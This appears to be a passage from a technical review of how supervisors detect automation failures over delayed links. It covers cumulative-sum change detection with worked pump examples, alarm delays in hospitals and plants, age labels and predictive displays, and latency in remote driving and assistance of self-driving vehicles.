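A supervisor can detect a flow dropping to zero from a single reading. A smaller change may take several readings to distinguish from ordinary variation, so the supervisor has to either act early and risk a false alarm or wait for more evidence while the failure continues.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way of making this choice. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. Each reading gets a score, which is the logarithm of how likely the reading would be after a failure divided by how likely it would be in normal operation. A reading that fits the failure better has a positive score, and one that fits normal operation better has a negative score. The test then follows three steps:

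1. Add the score of the new reading to the running total.
2. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
3. If the total has reached a chosen threshold, raise the alarm.

Without the second step, months of normal readings would build up a large negative total, and a failure would have to cancel it before the alarm could sound.

Suppose a pump normally moves 40 litres a second, and debris can cut this to 36. The flow meter takes one reading a minute, and its readings scatter around the true flow with a standard deviation of 4 litres a second. If the scatter follows the normal bell curve, the score works out as:

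score = (38 − reading) / 4

The average score is −0.5 in normal operation and +0.5 after the failure. In the table, the debris gets stuck just after 12:03, the readings take two minutes to arrive, and the threshold is 4.

| Reading taken | Reading arrives | Flow (litres/second) | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 | 12:03 | 41 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 12:02 | 12:04 | 37 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12:03 | 12:05 | 42 | −1.00 | 0 |
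| 12:04 | 12:06 | 35 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 12:05 | 12:07 | 39 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 12:06 | 12:08 | 33 | +1.25 | 1.75 |
| 12:07 | 12:09 | 36 | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| 12:08 | 12:10 | 34 | +1.00 | 3.25 |
| 12:09 | 12:11 | 38 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 12:10 | 12:12 | 35 | +0.75 | 4.00 |

The alarm sounds at 12:12, nine minutes after the failure. No single reading in the table is extreme enough to show that something is wrong. An alarm that went off at any single reading below 29 would cause about as many false alarms as this test, but it would take about 25 readings on average to detect the failure, while the test takes about eight.

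A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a guaranteed minimum of e^h readings for the average time to a false alarm, where h is the threshold. For a threshold of 4, that minimum is 55 readings, but the actual average in this example is much longer. The figures below come from a standard approximation.

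| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average readings needed to detect the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 minutes | 4.4 |
| 4 | 5.6 hours | 8.3 |
| 6 | 43 hours | 12.3 |
| 8 | 13 days | 16.3 |

Going from a threshold of 4 to one of 8 makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer but only doubles the number of readings needed. When false alarms are already rare, the relationship that Xie and colleagues give is approximately:

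readings needed = threshold / average score after the failure

Smaller failures have lower average scores and take longer to detect. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises by only a tenth of its standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the change after 60 samples. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have given a false alarm long before the change. This was a single run, so it shows the trade-off but not the average delay.

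Collecting enough readings to trigger an alarm can take up most of the exposure time. Suppose the invented system had this kind of failure and an alarm threshold of 4, and the supervisor responded as soon as the alarm sounded rather than at the next look. The average exposure time would still be about 800 seconds, because the readings after the first one take more than seven minutes to accumulate. Taking readings every 10 seconds instead of every 60 would reduce it to about 410 seconds, but false alarms would come almost every hour. Raising the threshold to 6 would bring false alarms back to about seven hours apart, with an exposure time of about 450 seconds.

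This improvement depends on the readings having independent errors. If a ripple in the water disturbs several readings in a row, more frequent readings add less evidence than calculated.

The best threshold depends on both the damage that builds up while the test is running and the annoyance of false alarms. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) makes this point about attacks on computer-controlled physical systems, where the expected damage from an undetected attack depends directly on the detector's performance. A supervisor might accept a false alarm every few hours if each one requires a short inspection and a missed failure would flood the site.

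### Constant delays and disordered readings

A known constant delay postpones the alarm without making the failure harder to detect. In the pump example, readings take two minutes to arrive. On a live link, the same ten readings would have the same scores, and their total would reach 4 at 12:10 instead of 12:12.

*Delay Optimal Event Detection on Ad Hoc Wireless Sensor Networks* (2011) similarly separates network delay, the time readings spend traveling, from decision delay, the time the detector takes to collect enough of them. In one of the paper's two schemes, the detector puts late readings back into their original order before using them. With that scheme, a designer can deal with the two delays separately when sensors take readings at regular intervals.

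The order of the readings matters because old readings can cancel new evidence. Suppose the reading from 12:03, which shows a healthy 42 litres a second, arrives late, just after the one from 12:09. A computer that scores readings as they arrive would subtract 1 from the total in the middle of the failure. At 12:12 the total would be only 3.25, too low to sound the alarm. With correct time stamps, the computer could put the reading in its correct place, recalculate the total and raise the alarm on time.

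Variable delays also distort rates of change. If the pit fills at 40 litres a second, two level readings taken a minute apart differ by 2,400 litres. If the computer calculates the rate from arrival times, the pit seems to be filling at 60 litres a second when the readings arrive 40 seconds apart, and at 30 when they arrive 80 seconds apart. Time stamps from the site solve this problem too, but they don't help when a reading never arrives.

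Missing readings can themselves be evidence of a failure. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (KV, Baba and colleagues, 2025) considers a wireless sensor on a machine whose failing bearing causes vibration that also disrupts the radio link. The paper's version of the cumulative-sum test scores each successful or failed transmission as well as each reading, so a series of failed transmissions can raise the total before any abnormal reading gets through. The test requires the rates of transmission failure both in normal operation and after the fault.

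The sensor in KV and colleagues' model repeats each transmission until it succeeds, so readings queue when the link is poor. If five readings are waiting when the machine fails, a sensor that sends the oldest first has to send all five before it can send one that shows the failure. Sending the newest first gets that reading to the detector sooner, although the older ones then arrive out of order. They argue that this can reduce the detection delay. They also found a best sampling rate in their numerical analysis, because evidence builds up slowly if the sensor takes readings too rarely and readings queue if it takes them too often.

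The proof that the test is close to optimal applies when false alarms become extremely rare. The detector then needs so many readings that their time in the queue hardly matters, but this delay can matter a great deal in a system that has to respond within minutes.

These results show what a statistical test can achieve. People don't calculate likelihoods in their heads, and a disordered display may confuse them even when a computer could easily correct for the disorder.

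### Alarms that wait on purpose

Some alarm systems deliberately add a delay to filter out changes that soon correct themselves. Hospitals have studied this most, because their monitors give so many alarms that staff begin to ignore them.

For *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit using delays* (2009), Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow recorded alarms and the staff's responses to them. According to Pierson's summary in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, each patient's room had about six alarms an hour, and only 23 percent led to any action within five minutes. Delaying each alarm by 19 seconds to check whether the change persisted would have prevented 67 percent of the alarms that were ineffective or that staff ignored.

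McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022) examined more than 150,000 hours of data from general hospital wards. Setting the alarm for low blood oxygen at 80 percent instead of 88 reduced alarms by 88 percent. Adding a 15-second delay removed 71 percent of the remaining alarms, so the two changes together would remove about 97 percent. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, alarms fell by 62 percent when the threshold was lowered from 90 to 88 percent and the delay was lengthened from 15 to 25 seconds. Because both settings changed, the figure doesn't show how much the delay contributed.

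The benefit depends on what the alarm measures. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, an extra 10 seconds of delay might have prevented 55 percent of alarms for a slow heartbeat and 42 percent for low oxygen, but only 11 percent for low blood pressure. The paper describes such estimates as hypothetical maximums, because the data could not show which patients would have recovered and which would have got worse.

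All these figures measure how many alarms sound, and they come from recorded alarms, not from trials that showed better staff responses or patient outcomes. They also don't show how often a delay would hold back an alarm for someone who needed help at once. Shortening the delay when a reading is further outside its limit can reduce that risk, as Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues (2015) did with data from operations. The cumulative-sum test works similarly, because extreme readings have high scores and bring the total to the threshold sooner.

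Process plants use comparable methods. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculate the delay caused by two of them:

- A delay timer raises the alarm only after several readings in a row have passed the limit.
- A deadband uses separate levels for raising and clearing the alarm, so a value that hovers around the limit doesn't keep switching it on and off.

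A delay timer can be very effective against random errors. Suppose that 5 percent of readings pass the limit in normal operation and 80 percent pass it after a failure, independently of one another. An alarm that reacts to single readings gives a false alarm every 20 readings on average and detects the failure after 1.25 readings. If the alarm requires three such readings in a row, the averages rise to about 8,400 readings between false alarms and 4.8 readings to detect the failure.

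Whether a system can tolerate such a delay depends on the rest of the exposure time. In the invented system, an alarm that sounded as soon as an abnormal reading arrived would remove the wait for the next look and cut the worst case from 706 to 406 seconds. The supervisor could then spend up to 194 seconds checking that the change persists and still stop the failure within the 600-second limit. With periodic looks instead of an alarm, an extra 19 seconds of checking would raise the share of failures stopped too late from 25 to 32 percent.

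Both kinds of delay add equally to the time a failure runs, but only the deliberate delay reduces false alarms. A slow link delays reports of both brief errors and real failures without filtering out either.

### A silent loss of reliability

Some automation keeps running after a failure but makes mistakes more often. The supervisor then has to notice a change in the error rate, and any single mistake is only weak evidence of one.

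*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. Participants first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. They then checked its answers in another 100 trials and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its reliability had fallen. The aid began at 75 or 90 percent correct, and its reliability then either stayed the same or dropped, unannounced, by 5 or 10 percentage points. Each participant went through 12 such scenarios.

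The researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate how large a drop had to be for half the participants to report it within a given number of trials.

| Trials | Drop needed from 75% reliability (points) | Drop needed from 90% reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The figures for 20 trials are extrapolations, because no participant experienced a drop of more than 10 points. The difference between the two starting levels was statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials, when people needed a larger drop to report a failure of the aid that had been more reliable. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who expect a machine to be reliable dismiss its early mistakes as chance.

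A lower figure in the table doesn't necessarily mean better detection, because participants also reported failures that had not happened. Based on the model's published values, a typical participant had about a 31 percent chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials when the 75 percent aid had not changed, and about a 9 percent chance when the 90 percent aid had not changed. People who worked with the less reliable aid were therefore quicker to report small drops in reliability partly because they were more willing to report a failure, whether or not one had happened, much like a cumulative-sum test with a low threshold.

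Even a perfectly attentive supervisor would need many trials to detect a fall in an aid's reliability from 90 to 80 percent. The expected number of mistakes in 20 trials rises from two to four, but an aid that is still 90 percent reliable also makes four or more mistakes in about 13 percent of 20-trial runs. After the drop, the average score per trial in the cumulative-sum test is only about 0.044, compared with 0.5 per reading for the partly blocked pump, so with a threshold of 4 the test would need roughly 90 trials to detect the change. The slow reports in the experiment are therefore not good evidence of complacency.

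Participants could check each answer immediately, so the experiment measured how people detect a failure from current information. If an aid made one decision a minute, half the participants would have reported a 10-point drop in accuracy within about 40 minutes. A two-minute information delay would extend that to only about 42 minutes, but an aid that started at 90 percent accuracy would make mistakes at twice its earlier rate throughout that time.

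## Designing displays for late information

A supervisor with late readings has to know how old they are, work out what has happened since, and remember which commands have yet to show an effect. A display can provide much of this information. Most of the evidence for such displays comes from experiments on controlling machines or judging positions, with very little from experiments on detecting automation failures.

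### Age labels

The simplest aid is a label that shows the age of each reading. The label should measure age from when the event occurred at the site, whereas the cockpit radar label measured it from when the image was created. The age should keep increasing while the reading stays on the screen.

The wording of the label matters too. Hua, in *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot’s Weather Related Judgment*, had 21 people compare pairs of radar images and say which was more recent. The labels gave the image's age, a clock time, or the time in UTC, the world standard that aviation uses. People were fastest and most accurate when the label gave the age. With the other two labels, readers have to subtract the time shown from the current time to find the age.

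People who know how old their information is can still misjudge the current situation. Hua also asked 30 student pilots to estimate their distance from moving storms, given the delay and the storm's speed. They underestimated the current distance, which is an error on the safe side. But when the delay was long and the storm fast, they overestimated the future distance, which could lead a pilot to fly too close. Hua describes the pilots' estimates as conservative, which doesn't fit these overestimates. The experiments tested time perception and situation awareness, not failure detection.

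### Stalled feeds

If the flow on the display stays at 40 litres a second, the pump may be running steadily or the readings may have stopped arriving. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an accident of the second kind at a chemical plant in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025). A disturbance in the process overloaded the control computer, which stopped updating the screens. The operators didn't realise this and kept moving valves, waiting for a response, until the valves were fully open or closed. This made the disturbance worse and eventually forced an emergency shutdown. These operators were controlling the process themselves, but a frozen screen could also keep someone supervising automation from detecting a failure.

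The NRC guidelines call for an alert when delays slow the display, and for a distinct change in its appearance when the information is no longer valid. They also suggest showing the date and time to show that the display is working. This is weak evidence when the monitored site is remote, because a clock on the supervisor's own computer keeps running after the link fails.

An age label gives the supervisor better evidence of whether a link has failed. Suppose a site takes a reading every minute and each reading takes two minutes to arrive. The displayed age then normally runs from 120 to 180 seconds, so the computer could cross out any reading older than 200 seconds. If the link fails just after a reading arrives, the supervisor finds out 80 seconds later, even if nobody has been watching the label. Sites that send a reading only when it changes, to reduce data use, also need to send a regular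 message that nothing has changed. Otherwise, the supervisor can't tell a steady pump from a failed link.

### Trends and rates

To estimate the current water level in the pit, the supervisor has to take the last reading and add the inflow since then. If the display shows how fast the water is rising, the supervisor doesn't have to guess the rate. With a graph of past readings, the supervisor can make the same estimate by eye by extending the line to the present.

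Showing trends can also help people detect problems. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* reviews research on a display for monitoring hospital patients and lists its lack of trends as a limitation, since a trend often gives warning before a vital sign reaches its alarm limit. A drift that is hard to notice from a single reading can become obvious when the display also shows the previous ten.

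However, calculating a rate magnifies measurement errors. Suppose each level reading at the pit can be wrong by 100 litres in either direction. If the computer uses two readings ten seconds apart, the rate can be wrong by 20 litres a second, and projecting it over two minutes can put the estimate off by 2,400 litres. Taking the readings a minute apart reduces the maximum error to 400 litres, but the rate then takes longer to reflect a real change.

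Experiments on more elaborate graphics have had mixed results. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a test that compared a graphical display of patients' breathing with a conventional monitor, both showing current information. Participants using the graphical display detected and treated the problem significantly faster in two of five simulated emergencies. In two others they made more wrong diagnoses, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

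Bad data may also do more harm when a graphic combines several readings into one shape. The NRC report describes a 2006 experiment by St-Cyr in which 20 students controlled a simulated process while some of its sensors gave noisy readings. The noise made no difference to students with a plain display, but those with a graphical display did worse and changed how they controlled the process. Late data could cause similar trouble if the shape mixes readings of different ages. Other research has found graphics helpful, especially in unexpected events, so the NRC doesn't conclude that designers should avoid them. It recommends distinguishing measured values from computed ones and keeping the individual readings available. A display of late data should therefore label a calculated rate as computed.

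### Predictive displays

A predictive display estimates the present for the supervisor and includes the effects of recent orders. It works in five steps:

1. The computer takes the newest reading and the time at which the sensor took it.
2. It lists the orders that could have affected the system since then.
3. It uses a model of the system to calculate what should have happened between the reading and now, with each order taking effect at the proper time.
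4. It draws the result beside the reading, in a different style and with a margin of error.
5. It repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives.

In the original pit example, the supervisor orders the standby pump at 10:03. At 10:05 the newest reading is two minutes old and shows 7,200 litres of extra water. The computer adds 4,800 litres for the inflow since then and subtracts the 400 litres the standby pump should have moved in its first minute, which gives an estimate of 11,600 litres. If the inflow could be anywhere from 35 to 45 litres a second, the estimate could be off by up to 600 litres either way. This margin grows with the age of the data, and a single line on the display would not show this.

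Engineers developed predictive displays for remote robots. Farajiparvar and colleagues mention work by Bejczy and others, who used a "phantom" robot, a drawn model that predicts how the real one will move. The operator can steer the phantom without waiting for the delayed picture. The NRC report describes predictive displays as an effective way to deal with delays, but the research it cites is also on remote robots, so it concerns control rather than monitoring.

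*Comparative Analysis of Model-Based Predictive Shared Control for Delayed Operation* (Costi, Scimeca and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a prediction helps when feedback is late. Five people lowered a robot arm onto an object and used a map of the pressure on the arm's tip to judge whether the object was hard or soft. The map was either live or delayed by two or four seconds. In one condition, the screen showed the delayed map together with the computer's prediction of the current pressure, based on the arm's height and records of earlier contacts.

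Without the prediction, participants were right 90 percent of the time on a live link, but their accuracy fell sharply with a delay. They saw the contact too late and pressed too hard, then pulled back so far that the arm often left the object. With the prediction, they overshot much less and their accuracy fell less, but they made decisions clearly faster only when the computer also helped to move the arm or moved it alone.

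These results probably overstate the benefit of the prediction. The computer received the arm's position over a separate channel with almost no delay, which a real remote site would not have. Everyone also did the trials without the prediction before the trials with it, so practice may explain some of the gain. The experiment tested control and object recognition, and the robot had no failures to detect.

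In remote driving, predictive displays have usually added markings to the late video, for example to show where the car is now. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026), a benchmark of ready-made video models, notes that these markings do not restore the visual information lost to the delay. Some newer systems instead generate predicted images of the current scene. According to the same paper, their developers have typically worked with structured environments and have not measured the accuracy of the predictions under delay in changing scenes such as traffic. A generated image may correctly show where a visible pedestrian has moved, but it cannot reliably show one who has just stepped out from behind a van.

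### How a prediction can hide a failure

For a supervisor watching for failures, the main weakness of a predictive display is that its model usually describes a healthy system. After a failure, the display keeps showing healthy behaviour until a reading contradicts it, and possibly for longer if the design makes the prediction more prominent than the readings.

Suppose the supervisor orders the standby pump at 10:03, but it never starts. The predictive display still shows water moving from 10:04 and full flow from 10:07. The first reading that should have shown some flow is taken at 10:05 and arrives at 10:07. At that moment the display predicts 13,200 litres of extra water, but the pit holds 16,800. The prediction would have rightly reassured an impatient supervisor in the original example, but here it is misleading.

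Predictions can hide a stalled feed too. Farajiparvar and colleagues describe statistical methods that substitute predictions for readings that have not yet arrived. If the link fails, a display using these methods could keep showing a plausible flow, and the supervisor would have no reason to suspect a failure unless the label gave the age of the last real reading.

The remedy is to show the difference between each reading and the model's prediction for the time the reading was taken. The table shows these differences for the standby pump that never starts.

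| Reading taken | Reading arrives | Predicted flow (litres/second) | Measured flow | Predicted extra water (litres) | Measured extra water | Gap in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | 10:06 | 0 | 0 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 0 |
| 10:05 | 10:07 | 13 | 0 | 11,600 | 12,000 | 400 |
| 10:06 | 10:08 | 27 | 0 | 12,800 | 14,400 | 1,600 |
| 10:07 | 10:09 | 40 | 0 | 13,200 | 16,800 | 3,600 |

The computer has to compare each reading with its prediction for the time the reading was taken. If it used its prediction for the present instead, even a healthy standby pump would seem to be failing. At 10:07 the newest reading would be 13 litres a second and the prediction 40, only because the reading is two minutes old. The computer also has to keep its old predictions. If it discarded them and restarted its forecast from every new reading, it would never show how far the water has departed from the plan.

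The margin of error determines how soon the gap becomes convincing evidence of failure. If the standby pump sometimes needs two minutes to prime instead of one, zero flow at 10:05 is normal. The first clear sign of failure is then the reading from 10:06, which arrives at 10:08. A designer may widen the margin to avoid false alarms, but too wide a margin delays detection, just as a high alarm threshold does.

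A gap shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in the pump, the flow meter or the model. The NRC report warns that operators may struggle to tell a failed sensor from a failed process. Related measurements help operators find the fault, as the pit's level reading does when the flow meter may be faulty. In a reactor, a computer can calculate the coolant flow from the power and the rise in temperature across the core, and compare it with the measured flow.

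The argument for showing the gap is based on this reasoning and on design guidance. Participants in Costi and colleagues' experiment could compare the predicted map with the delayed one, but they weren't looking for failures, so the experiment doesn't show whether people notice such a gap or how quickly.

### Showing the automation's orders

Displaying the automation's orders can give earlier evidence of some failures than displaying only its readings, because an order comes before its effect. Suppose the pit's controller mistakenly orders the pump to stop at 14:00, and the pump takes three minutes to run down. With a two-minute information delay, the order appears on the display at 14:02, next to a flow reading that still looks normal. A supervisor who notices the order can cancel it while the pump is still moving 13 litres a second. A supervisor with only the flow reading has to wait for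 it to fall and then decide whether the fall is deliberate. A constant delay postpones both signs equally, so the order still appears first.

*Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested whether people can use this kind of information. An experimenter played the part of the automation by moving a cursor with a joystick to follow one of three targets, switching targets every few seconds. Ten participants watched the cursor and all three targets and pressed a key to show which target the experimenter was following.

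In principle, the joystick helps because it shows where the cursor is about to go. If the experimenter pushes it in proportion to the distance left to the target, an observer can estimate the target's position:

target = cursor + joystick position / gain

The gain is how far the experimenter pushes the joystick for each unit of distance. In a simulation, this estimate had about 30 percent less error than the cursor's position alone. In the experiment, participants had no access to the joystick's movements, saw a linked joystick move in front of them, or rested a hand on it.

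| Access to the command | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay in selecting it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 |
| Sight | 84.7% | 0.56 |
| Touch | 88.3% | 0.49 |

Touch gave the best results, but only the difference in accuracy between touch and sight was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of access is better than none. Some participants ignored the moving joystick or found it distracting, and they had practised with touch but not with sight. But the experimenter followed the targets less accurately when participants had access to the joystick, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

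Gilbert and colleagues tested how well participants recognized what the automation was trying to do. This is relevant to failures in which the automation pursues the wrong goal, but participants knew that the target would keep changing, and they received all information without delay. The result for sight also came from a physical joystick, so a written list of commands or a line on a graph might work better or worse.

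A display should show each order next to the measured result, with the age of both, because an order alone doesn't show whether it was carried out. When the pit's coupling breaks, the controller still orders 40 litres a second, and only the flow reading shows that nothing is moving. In NASA's habitat study, the display still showed a power converter's switch as on after the converter had shut down.

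To avoid clutter, a designer can show the commanded and actual states together only when they disagree. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remote robot whose operator sees coloured models of its arms when the real arms can't follow, for example because of a network problem. Status indicators stay hidden when everything works, to avoid distracting the operator. The robot won the competition, but the win didn't test this feature separately. Hiding the indicators is riskier when messages are late or unreliable, because a clear screen could mean either that the arms are working or that the warning hasn't arrived. The operator's own computer therefore has to raise the warning when messages stop.

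### Remote vehicles and fleets

*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to self-driving cars that ask a remote operator questions, such as whether the car can turn before the next one arrives. A safe answer may become dangerous by the time the car acts on it. The display divides the road into squares and colours each by the probability of a collision there once the delay has passed. As the delay grows, the safe area generally shrinks or shifts.

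The method was tested in a driving simulator, with 100 runs for each combination of traffic situation and delay. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Delay (milliseconds) | Merging, delay ignored | Merging, delay included | Right turn, delay ignored | Right turn, delay included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 16% | 80.8% | 9% |
| 300 | 100% | 37% | 82.8% | 34% |
| 400 | 100% | 66% | 97.3% | 72.8% |

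In left turns, including the delay cut the share of runs with collisions from almost half to 12 percent at 200 milliseconds, and from 53.8 to 37.1 percent at 400 milliseconds. The benefit shrank with longer delays in all three situations.

In Xie and colleagues' study, a program took the place of a human operator and held the car back whenever the calculated collision probability exceeded 30 percent. They define the delay as the network time plus the operator's response time, so even 400 milliseconds is unrealistically short. Drivers who were already watching the road took one to two seconds to respond to obvious steering failures, and a remote operator also has to read a question and understand the scene. The collision figures therefore don't show that the map would still help at the longer delays expected with real operators.

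*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* reports a 2025 study in which 36 participants clicked through an online prototype of a remote operator's screen. While the vehicle drove itself, the screen showed either the full set of information or a reduced set. Both versions changed from green to blue when the vehicle needed human input. Participants rated how usable the screen was, but not how well it helped them detect failures. The colour change would not help with a silent failure, because the vehicle would not ask for input.

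A supervisor of many vehicles also has to choose which one to look at. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language model that ranks vehicles by urgency. Each vehicle sends a message of about 40 kilobytes with nearby roads, detected objects and its planned path, instead of about 25 megabytes of camera images. The model describes the situation in words and scores it from 0 (a safe and efficient plan) to 10 (immediate danger).

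The smaller messages took 80 to 200 milliseconds on public 5G, compared with 800 to 1,000 for the images. But the model then took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 60 metres. The ranking could help with a vehicle that is stuck or about to enter a difficult junction, but it would often come too late for an imminent collision.

On 1,982 examples, 12.1 percent of the scores were wrong, compared with 15.1 percent for a similar model that received the information as text. Peng and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it was below the human-checked rating or more than two points above it. So a 9 for a vehicle that deserved a 10 counts as an error, even though it would still put the vehicle near the top of the list. The error rate doesn't show how often a dangerous vehicle would end up near the bottom, where a supervisor might not look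 for some time.

They tested the system on recorded drives, replacing the human driver's path with an unsuitable one in some of them, and left tests with human operators to future work. The system also catches bad plans more easily than failures of the vehicle's perception. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from its message too, and the model may give a low score to a vehicle that is about to hit someone.

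## Deciding what the machine must do without waiting for the supervisor

When a failure causes harm faster than anyone can correct it remotely, watching the display more closely doesn't help. At the pit with room for only 4,000 litres, even live readings cannot prevent a flood, so the site or the machine has to change.

### Five remedies

| Remedy | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the delay | Faster links, more frequent readings, more staff | The remaining delays still exceed the time to harm |
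| Slow the process | Less output | The process is still too fast, or people speed it up again after a quiet year |
| Hold an action until someone approves it | A wait before every action, including harmless ones | The situation changes before the approval arrives, or waiting is itself harmful |
| Make the action reversible | Spare capacity or backups | Nobody notices the mistake until it is too late to reverse |
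| Let the machine protect itself | Extra equipment and unnecessary stops | The protection breaks down or responds to a false reading |

Shortening the delay would not be enough to keep this pit from flooding. Even if engineers installed a live link and kept the standby pump primed, the supervisor would still take a minute to rule out a failed flow meter, and 2,400 litres would run in during that time. The pit would then gain another 3,600 litres and flood during the three minutes the pump takes to reach full flow.

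Slowing the process would work. If an upstream gate limited the inflow to 10 litres a second, the supervisor could respond as in the original example, with readings two minutes old, and the extra water would peak at about 2,600 litres. But the site would handle only a quarter of its usual flow.

Requiring the supervisor's approval suits actions that the machine can safely postpone, such as opening a second inlet. It does not help when a coupling breaks, because water keeps running in while the supervisor decides. An overflow basin would make the flood reversible until the basin filled, because the supervisor could pump the water back.

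The machine could also protect itself with a local switch that starts the primed standby pump as soon as the flow stops. The pit takes in 3,600 litres while the pump starts up and has room for only 400 more, so the switch must act within ten seconds. That is ample time for a switch, but a supervisor whose display is two minutes behind would see the stoppage too late. However, a failed flow meter would also trigger the switch. Both pumps would then run when one was enough and could empty the pit, so the switch also needs a level sensor that stops the standby pump when the water gets low.

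### Remote driving and remote assistance

The same problem is more severe in driverless vehicles, because a car can do harm in less than a second. How much the delay matters depends on what the remote person does.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides a vehicle's automation into three stages: sensing its surroundings, planning a path, and acting by operating the steering, throttle and brakes. In remote assistance, the vehicle uses the person's input for sensing or planning but still drives itself. In remote driving, the person's input goes straight to the controls.

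A person using a steering wheel can be giving remote assistance rather than driving remotely. Suppose a vehicle stops because it cannot tell a shadow from an obstacle. A remote person might respond by turning the wheel, as if to go around the object, or by holding it straight. Shi and colleagues count this as remote assistance if the vehicle uses the response only as information about the object and then plans its own path.

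Late video directly disrupts a remote driver's steering, but a remote assistant can take several seconds to answer as long as the vehicle can safely wait or keep driving in the meantime.

### How far a car travels during the delay

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives May Mobility's usual one-way delay as 100 to 140 milliseconds and its worst case as 500. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in 120 milliseconds and 6.9 metres in 500.

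The supervisor's response usually takes much longer than the link delay. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, and the car needs 12 metres to brake to a stop. The brakes have to engage within the first 8 metres, which the car covers in about 0.6 seconds. If the video and command delays total 0.2 seconds, the remote driver has 0.4 seconds to see the pedestrian and press the pedal. Even drivers already watching the road need one to two seconds to respond to an obvious steering failure, so the car has to brake by itself, because a remote driver would probably be too late even with an instant link.

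People who aren't already driving can take longer still. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed research on drivers asked to take over from automated cars. In one earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

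A warning time based on the average driver would be too short for the slowest drivers, but drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. A remote driver also has to connect to the car and make sense of an unfamiliar scene, so times measured with drivers inside the car are probably too short for remote takeovers.

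### Delays measured in 2026

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked the seven companies how long information takes to travel between their vehicles and their remote assistants. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | None reported |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | None reported |
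| Nuro | 200 | None reported |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 |

The companies may not have measured the same delay, since a figure for the network alone would leave out the delay added by the camera and the screen. Waymo's figures are medians, according to its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026).

Moving Waymo's overseas staff closer would do little to make their advice more current. The senator's office criticises the company because its delay is two thirds longer for staff abroad, but at 50 km/h a car travels only 1.4 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds. Waymo says that a request and its answer take a matter of seconds altogether, and in three seconds the car would travel 42 metres. Whether the vehicle can stay safe during those seconds matters more than where the staff are.

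A tenth of a second can matter in remote driving. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured the delay of a video link in Modena, Italy. In the laboratory, most frames took 150 to 160 milliseconds to get from the camera to the screen. Roadside short-range radio would add 2 or 3 milliseconds and 5G about 18 to 20, so the network would be a small part of the total delay.

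Cauchi and colleagues conclude that remote driving is feasible, but they tested no remote driver, and their total delay includes no measurement of commands travelling back to the car. In their road tests over 5G, the share of data packets that arrived often fell to about 90 percent in narrow streets and at complex junctions, where a remote driver may need the picture most.

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, tested how delay affects steering. A computer program took the remote driver's place and tried to keep a simulated car in its lane at 30 km/h, using only the delayed video and the car's speed. They added delays to the video, the commands or both, and ran 30 trials of each combination. The table's total delay combines the median video and command delays they measured, including the equipment's own delay.

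| Added to video (milliseconds) | Added to commands (milliseconds) | Total delay (milliseconds) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 70 | 30 of 30 |
| 75 | 0 | About 145 | 28 of 30 |
| 150 | 0 | About 220 | 15 of 30 |
| 225 | 0 | About 295 | 11 of 30 |
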